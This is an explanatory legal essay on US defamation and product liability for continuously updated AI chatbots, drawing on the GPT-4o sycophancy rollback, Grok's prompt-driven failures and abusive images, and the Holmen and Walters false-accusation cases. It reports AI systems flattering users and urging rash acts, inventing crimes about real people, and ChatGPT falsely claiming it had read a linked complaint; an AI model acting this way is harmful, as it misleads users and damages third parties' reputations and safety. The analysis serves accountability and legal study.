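# Continuously updated AI products and liability for harmful outputs

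## How publishers and manufacturers are held liable, and how AI products are updated

Companies that develop AI products and offer them to users (AI vendors) can face two old bodies of US law when an output, such as text or an image generated for a user, does harm. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and product liability law covers goods that injure people or damage property. Courts developed both around things that stay the same after they are published or sold, such as a printed newspaper or a ladder. AI vendors change their products every few weeks, often without notice. Suppose that on Monday a chatbot falsely tells a user that Ellen Marsh, a hypothetical bookkeeper, went to prison for embezzlement. By Friday, the same question gets an answer that mentions no crime, and the vendor calls Monday's answer an error that it has since fixed. The question is whether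 updating a product often and describing harmful outputs as fixed errors lets the vendor avoid the responsibility that a newspaper bears for a false story, or a manufacturer for a defective ladder.

A vendor could base its defence on any of five claims. The first is that courts judge a product as it was when sold, so a product that never stops changing escapes judgment. The second is that the version running when the harm occurred is gone or cannot be reproduced, so the injured person cannot prove a defect. The third is that each new version wipes out whatever the vendor knew about earlier failures. The fourth is that a quick fix ends the matter, and that the injured person cannot use the fix as evidence. The fifth is that calling errors normal bugs, and warning of them, lowers what users may believe or demand. Each claim is based on a real legal rule or a real fact about how the products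 run.

### False statements: the newspaper and the bookseller

To win a defamation suit, Marsh must show that a false statement of fact about her reached someone else and harmed her reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter in an open casebook, explains that an opinion doesn't qualify unless it implies undisclosed facts. Lawyers call the communication to someone else "publication," and the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge requires only that the statement reach "a person or persons other than the plaintiff." A chatbot's answer can therefore count as published if a single stranger reads it, but not if only Marsh does.

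Her injury should be easy to prove, because courts presume harm from an accusation of serious crime, even a spoken one, according to a course outline from Lewis & Clark Law School. However, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern must prove either actual malice or a real injury to reputation, according to the outline.

Actual malice, one of two standards of fault, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. It does not require spite. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to prove actual malice, while a private person usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In *Denny v. Mertz* (1982), a stockholder who was trying to oust a company's management sued over an item in *Business Week*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he was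 not a public figure, so he could recover his actual damages by proving that the magazine's publisher had been negligent. He still had to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages.

The two standards require different evidence against an AI vendor. Marsh can argue negligence from the way the vendor built and tested the chatbot. Actual malice depends on the vendor's state of mind, and nobody there read Monday's sentence before the user did. Marsh would probably need to show that someone at the vendor knew about the accusation, which in practice means that someone had complained. If Marsh complains on Tuesday, the vendor replaces the version on Thursday, and the new version repeats the accusation a month later, the vendor may answer that it knew only about the old one.

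Fault also depends on the defendant's role in publishing or distributing the material. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, including letters from outsiders, because its editors choose the content and can check it first. A bookseller stocks thousands of books by other people and cannot read them all. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who merely passes on another person's words is therefore liable only if he knows or has reason to know that they are defamatory, usually because he has been notified. The Restatement is a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

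Acting quickly helps a bookseller much more than it helps a newspaper. A bookseller who takes a book off the shelf as soon as she hears of the problem has normally met her obligations. A newspaper that prints a correction may reduce the damages it owes, but it has still published Monday's edition. An AI vendor resembles the bookseller in that no employee reads each output. However, the bookseller can point to an author, whereas the vendor's own chatbot composed the sentence about Marsh.

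### Defective products

Product liability fits better if the same chatbot instead tells a user on Monday to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), whose main provisions appear in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a commercial seller liable when a defective product harms people or property. The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect.

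- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design or from other typical units, in the wording of the Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003). One ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung.
- A design defect is in every unit. The whole line of ladders is too narrow to stand safely.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a danger, for instance that the ladder conducts electricity.

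The maker of the ladder with the cracked rung is liable even if its inspectors did everything right. This is strict liability, which requires proof of a defect that caused harm but not proof that the maker was careless. In a negligence case, the injured person must show what the maker should have done differently. How far strict liability extends beyond manufacturing defects like the cracked rung has been disputed for decades. Section 402A of the American Law Institute's 1965 text applied it broadly and measured defects by what consumers expect, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship. The Institute's 1998 text keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design defects, it requires a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, which makes the test much closer to negligence.

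Courts use two tests for design defects, and the California Supreme Court adopted both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use or misuse, according to the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). The risk-utility test, which the California court called "risk-benefit", weighs a design's dangers against its advantages and the cost of a safer design. The court insisted that jurors evaluate the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, which distinguishes even this test from negligence.

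The consumer-expectation test gives some support to the claim about expectation, since a user who sees a disclaimer (the vendor's notice that outputs may be wrong) under every answer arguably expects less of the answers. The risk-utility test is less favorable to a vendor that repairs quickly. If the vendor could stop the product from recommending the dangerous dose by Friday, the injured user will say that it could have done so on Monday, and will offer Friday's version as the safer alternative design. The vendor will reply that nobody had seen the problem before Monday.

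Under the 1998 Restatement, any of the three defects must exist "at the time of sale or distribution," because the maker cannot control what happens to the product afterwards. A ladder's maker, for example, cannot stop a customer from sawing off a rung. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing for CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and litigation, has outlined how each side would argue a case about an AI product whose behaviour changes after it ships. Plaintiffs would say that the maker had a duty to monitor the product and step in. The defence would say that the product was sound when sold and that later inputs outside the maker's control changed it. Ramos sees merit in both arguments and no clear framework in the courts for choosing between them.

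The defence argument suits a machine that goes on learning in the customer's hands. It suits a chatbot much less well, because the chatbot runs on the vendor's own computers and the vendor makes the changes. It is unclear in what sense such a product has been sold and left the maker's control. The sale could be dated to the day the user signed up, to the latest update (any change the vendor makes to a version already in use, announced or not), or to the moment of the answer. The defence's claim about timing works only if the sale is dated to sign-up. On either later date, the version that recommended the dose is the one the vendor was distributing, so constant change does not excuse the vendor. In 2024 the EU adopted a different rule on timing for products that stay under the maker's control.

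US law has one older exception to the time-of-sale rule. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn *after* the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The duty alarmed industry. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes the two professors who drafted the Restatement, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty." Section 10 therefore sets four conditions, and a plaintiff has to meet all of them:

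1. The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered these conditions in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had put its only notice about riding there on a dashboard decal, which a person on the back would not see. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a man who had died in such a fall had written to Textron asking for a warning on the back of its cars. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would accept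 section 10 and allowed evidence on it at trial, without finding Textron liable. At this preliminary stage, the judge also counted a later change against Textron, treating the warning it added to the back of its cars in 2008 as a sign that a reasonable seller could have thought one necessary.

A ladder manufacturer often has no practical way to identify and reach the owners of its ladders. A chatbot vendor has accounts for many of its users and can show them a notice the same day, so it would have trouble arguing that a warning was impractical. It would more likely dispute what it knew and how serious the risk was.

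These rules apply only if there is a product, and for decades US courts mostly held that software was not one. Berbari and Laws trace the reasons in *From Code to Courtroom*. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and statutes in Tennessee and Ohio also refer to tangible things. Some courts treated software as information. In *James v. Meow Media* (2000), a case about video games, a federal court in Kentucky held that "intangible thoughts, ideas, and expressive content" are not products. Other courts treated software as a service, as a New York federal court did with Amazon's website in 2018 and a California federal court did with Airbnb's app in 2022. Under either label, an injured person could not claim strict liability. The distinction has begun to grow less clear, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot app can be a product for some claims.

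### What an update changes

An update can change any part of an AI product. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the model weights, system prompts, retrieval, misuse classifiers, settings, hardware and serving software, and observe that vendors change these on their own schedules, often while keeping the same public name.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. What the model has learned about Ellen Marsh is spread across them, so an engineer cannot simply delete her entry. To change the weights, the vendor has to train the model further, which can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The system prompt is much easier to change. It contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the vendor gives the model before the user's message. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company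 made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational through a system prompt update on January 22, 2026.

Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A vendor could block every answer that puts Marsh's name near the word "prison" without changing the weights. Search tools fetch web pages for the model to draw on, so an answer can also change when someone edits a page, even if the vendor updates nothing.

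Vendors also change a product's settings, sometimes by mistake. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spends reasoning before it answers. It also accidentally lowered the "Extended" level, which users choose when they want more reasoning, and restored that level on February 4. For those 25 days, the product departed from OpenAI's own specification, which is about as close as a chatbot comes to a manufacturing defect, although the fault was not confined to a few units. Other changes last only days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

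Marsh cannot tell from Friday's clean answer which of these things happened, and the difference matters to her. If the vendor retrained the model, the accusation may be gone for good. If it added a filter to the chatbot, the same weights may still produce the accusation in another product without the filter.

The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify which model produced an answer, because it refers to an app and OpenAI keeps changing the model behind it. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the move to GPT-6, with a model called Sol for paying users and, starting a day later, one called Luna for free users. Two people asking ChatGPT the same question that week could have been using different models. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on their successors, so one transcript can contain answers from two models.

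Developers get a steadier product because they can often choose a dated version of a model. They reach the models through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests. OpenAI's *chat-latest*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that these dated "snapshots" lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The name "chat-latest", by contrast, refers to whatever model the ChatGPT app currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company changed the model behind that name in August, October and November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use.

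Tests run through an API may not show how the consumer app behaves, even when the API name is meant to track the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT app with the API names that OpenAI offers for studying it, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. With GPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, as the app did, and the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. The paper also compared its October 2025 API results for ChatGPT-5 with an August test under the same name. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour predominated by a similar margin in October. The sample is small, with 14 opening prompts, and the API name was a "latest"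 one, which is not guaranteed to stay the same. Still, a plaintiff's expert who tested the API in October would learn rather little about how the app behaved in August.

It is harder to establish how constant the dated versions are. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and recorded the "fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. The steadiest name, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, produced 37 different codes, and the most common one covered only 18.8 percent of the answers. Different hardware or serving software could account for this, so it does not show that the weights changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in the outputs themselves. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x"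 to 189 API endpoints and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word of its answer. They found 37 suspected undisclosed changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Together, the studies suggest that OpenAI moves its dated versions between many machine configurations without altering their behaviour much.

Outsiders may find that harder to check in future. OpenAI has marked the fingerprint as deprecated, and according to its changelog, the GPT-6 Astra model it released in September 2026 does not report the probabilities the second method needs.

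### Why one version gives different answers

Marsh's clean Friday answer may not reflect any change at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token $i$, and the software then draws one at random. Chauvin and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance of drawing token $i$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

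Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely candidates. Suppose the model has written "Ellen Marsh is a" and has only two candidates for the next word, "bookkeeper" with a score of 5 and "felon" with a score of 3. It picks "felon" about 12 percent of the time at temperature 1, and just under 2 percent at temperature 0.5. If Marsh's expert asks this unchanged version the question ten times at temperature 1, there is a 28 percent chance that the accusation never appears. For the same reason, a few clean answers after an update are weak evidence that the vendor has repaired anything.

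Answers to the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top candidate. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, servers process a user's prompt in a batch with other people's prompts, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their scores can swap them, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word.

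*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. When they put the same questions to the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in the other. Anyone who wants to show that an update changed an answer has to find a difference larger than these rates.

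## How vendors explain failures: ChatGPT and Grok, 2025 to 2026

Vendors can often tell which change to a chatbot caused a bad answer, but outsiders rarely can. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have both published accounts of what went wrong with their products. Lawyers on either side could use these accounts, the vendor's to stress how quickly each failure ended and the plaintiff's to stress how much the vendor knew.

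### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

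The sycophancy arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, software scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

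Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a user announces a rash plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total score, the frank answer wins 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

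The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, as did those of its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version before everyone else. However, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers who tried the new version by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite these impressions because the test results were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

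By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for roughly five days.

OpenAI admitted in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "fell short" and had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later, longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good, and to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. Plaintiffs in California have since filed suits alleging deaths linked to GPT-4o.

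### Grok's instructions

Grok answers users in public on X, the social network xAI owns. On May 14, 2025, it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software. VentureBeat quoted xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or disclose the wording of the change.

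xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused xAI founder Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI apologised and explained itself at length, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Late on July 7, it had updated code "upstream" of the model, which helps determine what text the model receives. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to that text. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and blamed three lines. They told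 Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok reinforced hate speech that was already in a thread on X.

The update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X. In its full statement, xAI (2025) said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It said it had deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the failure to confirm the fix, and added pre-release checks.

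Musk's own explanations do not fit xAI's well. On July 9, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Maginative (2025), he wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. xAI had just ruled out this underlying language model as the cause.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also deliberately updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed that line on July 8 (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). xAI did not include the line in the list of instructions it later blamed, so the line's part in the failure remains unclear.

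### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users were prompting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. X's safety team responded on January 3 by blaming those users and warning that it could suspend their accounts. The team offered no apology and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026).

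Eleven days later, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and it added restrictions by location, DW reported. It also limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, according to TechSpot (2026), which noted reports that users could easily get around the block. Reporters could still make such pictures that evening with a free account in the separate Grok app, according to TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). Musk blamed "user requests" and the occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts.

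X and xAI now also argue in court that users are responsible. In July 2026, xAI sued a user in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first suit of this kind, and it came while other plaintiffs were arguing in their own suits that xAI itself was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). One of those suits, a class action that three women began, had five plaintiffs by July, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11.

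Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images Grok has already produced. If the plaintiff can prove that, xAI could hardly argue that each new version is unaffected by the harmful outputs of earlier ones.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X in February. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, alleging that they had disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). Virginia also alleges that X gave users "false reassurances" that their images would be safe (Attorney General of Virginia, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). (SpaceX is now the parent company of X and xAI.) Both states want money and court orders, and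 they have yet to prove their allegations (Free Press Journal, *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*, 2026).

### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons.

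In March 2025, the Vienna digital rights group noyb (2025) complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The complaint rests on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies and which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. This rule applies whether or not the error was published. A US defamation suit would probably have failed, because there is no sign that anyone but Holmen saw the answer before he made it public.

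When Holmen first complained to OpenAI, the company sent him a template answer, according to noyb. After noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI told reporters that it was still reviewing the matter and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT "which has since been enhanced with online search capabilities", as quoted in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The second point is close to the defence that a fixed error is no longer the vendor's problem. OpenAI did not say in that statement that it had broken any rule.

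In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after an update made it search the web for people's names. But noyb objects that the false data may still be in the model, and that only full retraining could make him sure it was gone. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. If the same is true here, the update changed what ChatGPT displays about Holmen but left the error in the model.

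The evidence about the original answer is thin. The Decoder put the question to ChatGPT and four rival chatbots and could not reproduce the accusation. OpenAI had changed the model by then, so the test shows little about how ChatGPT answered in August 2024. But noyb had released only a screenshot, not the whole conversation. It also acknowledged to the BBC that Holmen's other searches that day, including one for his brother, could have influenced the answer. noyb says the answer also came up in other users' accounts, but The Decoder found that it had shared no evidence of this.

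No regulator has decided the complaint, which is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In late November 2026, twenty months after filing, noyb listed it as pending, with no entry in its log since June 30, 2025.

Holmen would receive no money even if he won, because noyb asked on his behalf for orders to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine that would not go to him. OpenAI's two statements about sycophancy and xAI's statements of May and July 2025 offered nobody compensation, but the people who appear in Grok's images are suing for it.

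### Whether these failures were bugs

The word "bug" does not appear in either of OpenAI's statements on sycophancy or in xAI's July statement. Willison (2025), a software developer, used it when he praised the longer OpenAI statement as a good outage report about "an AI personality bug". It also appeared in Grok's replies to users, which called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated".

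"Bug" is the wrong word for the flattery in GPT-4o, unless the word covers every result that a company regrets. A bug is usually a mistake in code that makes a program do something its author did not intend, and the flattering version had no such mistake that anyone has identified. Training produced a model that earned high scores on the reward signals OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, and its published principles discourage sycophancy, but the behaviour came from its choice of reward signals and reached the public because the company chose to launch.

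Grok's July failure was partly a bug, because a coding error added the old instructions, if xAI's account is right. That error does not explain why someone at xAI had written those instructions, or why the model praised Hitler after receiving them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. In May, by contrast, a person had changed the prompt on purpose. Grok produced the sexualised images at its users' request, and the states blame the choices made in building it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

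False statements about people, like the one about Holmen, are the hardest failures to describe as bugs. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen calls such invention "an inherent feature" of probabilistic models trained to produce coherent language. A vendor could use this view to argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never makes things up, but it could not then easily claim that its latest update had fixed the problem.

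Calling a failure a "bug" probably would not help a vendor in a product liability case. xAI wrote that its update caused Grok to "deviate from its intended behavior", which is very close to describing a manufacturing defect, for which taking care is no defence. If the cause is a training choice, the plaintiff has the harder task of proving a design defect and identifying a reasonable alternative design. For GPT-4o, the obvious candidate is the earlier version that OpenAI restored within about a day. OpenAI could answer that the earlier version lacked the update's benefits, which the risk-utility test weighs against its dangers.

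### The argument from constant updating, and the reply

A vendor's lawyer could use these accounts to support all five of the claims described earlier, each of which depends on a premise.

1. The claim about timing, that a constantly changing product escapes judgment, assumes that whatever a vendor offers today is a different product from the one that did the harm. The flattering GPT-4o lasted five days, and nobody can use it now.
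2. The claim about proof, that nobody can prove a defect in a version that is gone, assumes that only a test of that version could reveal the defect. The Decoder's failed attempts to reproduce the Holmen answer show the difficulty.
3. The claim about knowledge, that a new version wipes out what the vendor knew, assumes that different versions fail for different reasons. xAI blamed a person in May and a piece of code in July.
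4. The claim about repair, that a quick fix ends the matter, assumes that the law's main aim is to stop the harm, and that vendors would repair less readily if each repair counted as a confession. US courts accept some of this, and generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove fault.
5. The claim about expectation, that warnings lower what people may believe or demand, assumes that the warning reaches whoever might suffer from the error. ChatGPT tells its users that it "can make mistakes".

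A plaintiff's lawyer would reply that the same facts show that the vendor, unlike a ladder maker, keeps a lot of control over its product after release. OpenAI moved all GPT-4o users to another version in about a day, and xAI switched Grok off across all of X. Each update is also a new decision to distribute the product. OpenAI's staff knew about the testers' doubts when they decided to launch the update. Its release date is also known, so a court could judge the update as it stood on that date. The claim about timing therefore looks weak on these facts.

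The vendors also had good records. OpenAI still had the earlier version and could describe who had doubted the new one. xAI could date its faulty update to the hour and replay the threads that had triggered Grok's failures. Both companies could therefore investigate failures that no outsider could reproduce. However, these records help an injured person only if she can get them. A US plaintiff can demand them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, but her suit has to survive that long. Holmen has had no such access, and noyb says that OpenAI does not answer people's requests to see the data it holds on them. The claim about proof still largely holds for anyone who has not yet reached discovery.

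The records also count against the claim that vendors did not know of the risks. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update. By July, xAI had publicly blamed Grok's prompt for two earlier failures, so it knew how much damage a few unchecked lines of instructions could do. xAI can fairly answer that the July instructions were introduced in a different way. Vendors have a stronger answer in defamation cases, because a vendor can know that its chatbot makes things up without knowing that it has made up a particular story about a particular person.

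The plaintiff would argue that the vendor could have repaired the product sooner, and the vendor would call this hindsight. That answer is reasonable for the July code change, which xAI says it began investigating the next morning. It is less convincing for the images, because X left Grok unchanged when it first responded to the complaints and announced a block only eleven days later. However, the plaintiff's position could discourage disclosure. A plaintiff would want to quote OpenAI's candid account of its testing. If vendors lose cases because of such accounts, they have reason to publish statements like xAI's in May, which left out the name of the person responsible and the words that person had added.

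The claim about expectation has a gap that updates cannot fix, because vendors show their disclaimers to users and the injured person is often someone else. The women and children in Grok's images had not agreed to anything. A neighbour who heard the story about Holmen second-hand would not have seen the notice under the answer. European data protection authorities' joint task force on ChatGPT also concluded that OpenAI's warnings help people avoid misreading outputs but do not satisfy the accuracy rule, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Disclaimers help vendors more in US defamation suits, where the question is often what a reader would have believed.

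## Warnings of error as a defence: Walters v. OpenAI and Wolf River Electric v. Google

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation suit in Georgia in 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The only person who read the accusation in the chat was a journalist with good reasons to doubt it. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries also made a false accusation against it, and that its customers believed what they read.

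### What the journalist asked and what ChatGPT answered

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights. In 2023 he also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group. On May 3 of that year, SAF sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, and sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what Riehl did next, based on his chat logs and his deposition, the sworn testimony he gave before trial.

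Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and entered only the complaint's web address. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and ChatGPT replied within a second that it could not read or retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of SAF. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, and it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters hosts two national radio shows on gun rights, has never been SAF's treasurer, and had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade.

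By then, Riehl had seen several warnings. When users signed up or logged in, OpenAI told them that ChatGPT might give incorrect information. He had twice accepted terms of use with a similar warning, the second time that same day, when he bought a subscription. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Later in the chat, a ChatGPT response stated that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before SAF sued. He also knew from experience that it could give "flat-out fictional" answers.

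Riehl checked this output with a web search, which turned up no accusation against Walters. The case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. Riehl then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF and supposedly the man suing Walters, who told him that ChatGPT had made it all up. The episode took about an hour and a half, and he never published the story.

The two sides disagreed about whether Riehl had believed any of the summary in the meantime. OpenAI cited his testimony that he immediately saw that it was wrong. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters quoted other parts of the same deposition, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect Walters. Riehl had discounted ChatGPT's statement that it could not go online because it then behaved as though it could. The two accounts are easier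 to reconcile than either side admitted, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT was not describing the complaint he had sent but wondered whether it had found a different lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and argued that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion.

The next day, Riehl and Walters each retyped the original prompts, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. That would have been a serious problem for Walters if he had needed to reproduce the answer, but Riehl's log survived, and nobody disputed what ChatGPT had written. In a defamation case, a saved transcript can remove much of the difficulty of proof, because the plaintiff has to prove the words without having to rerun the version that produced them.

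### The Georgia court's grounds

Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had published nothing because its terms of use make each output a draft that belongs to the user. The court refused in January 2024, in an *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* that gives no reasons. After discovery, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the undisputed facts mean the other side could not win at trial. Judge Tracie Cason granted it on May 19, 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent reasons for the ruling: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could recover no damages.

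Under Georgia law, the test for defamatory meaning is whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason decided that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not. She relied on ChatGPT's messages about the link and its cutoff date, OpenAI's general disclaimers, and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the standard also gives the reader "time for reflection". This may explain why Riehl's temporary suspicion of Walters did not send the case to a jury.

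Georgia courts assess negligence by comparing a publisher's care with the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would invent facts, or "hallucinate". Cason replied that such a rule would impose strict liability for every mistaken output.

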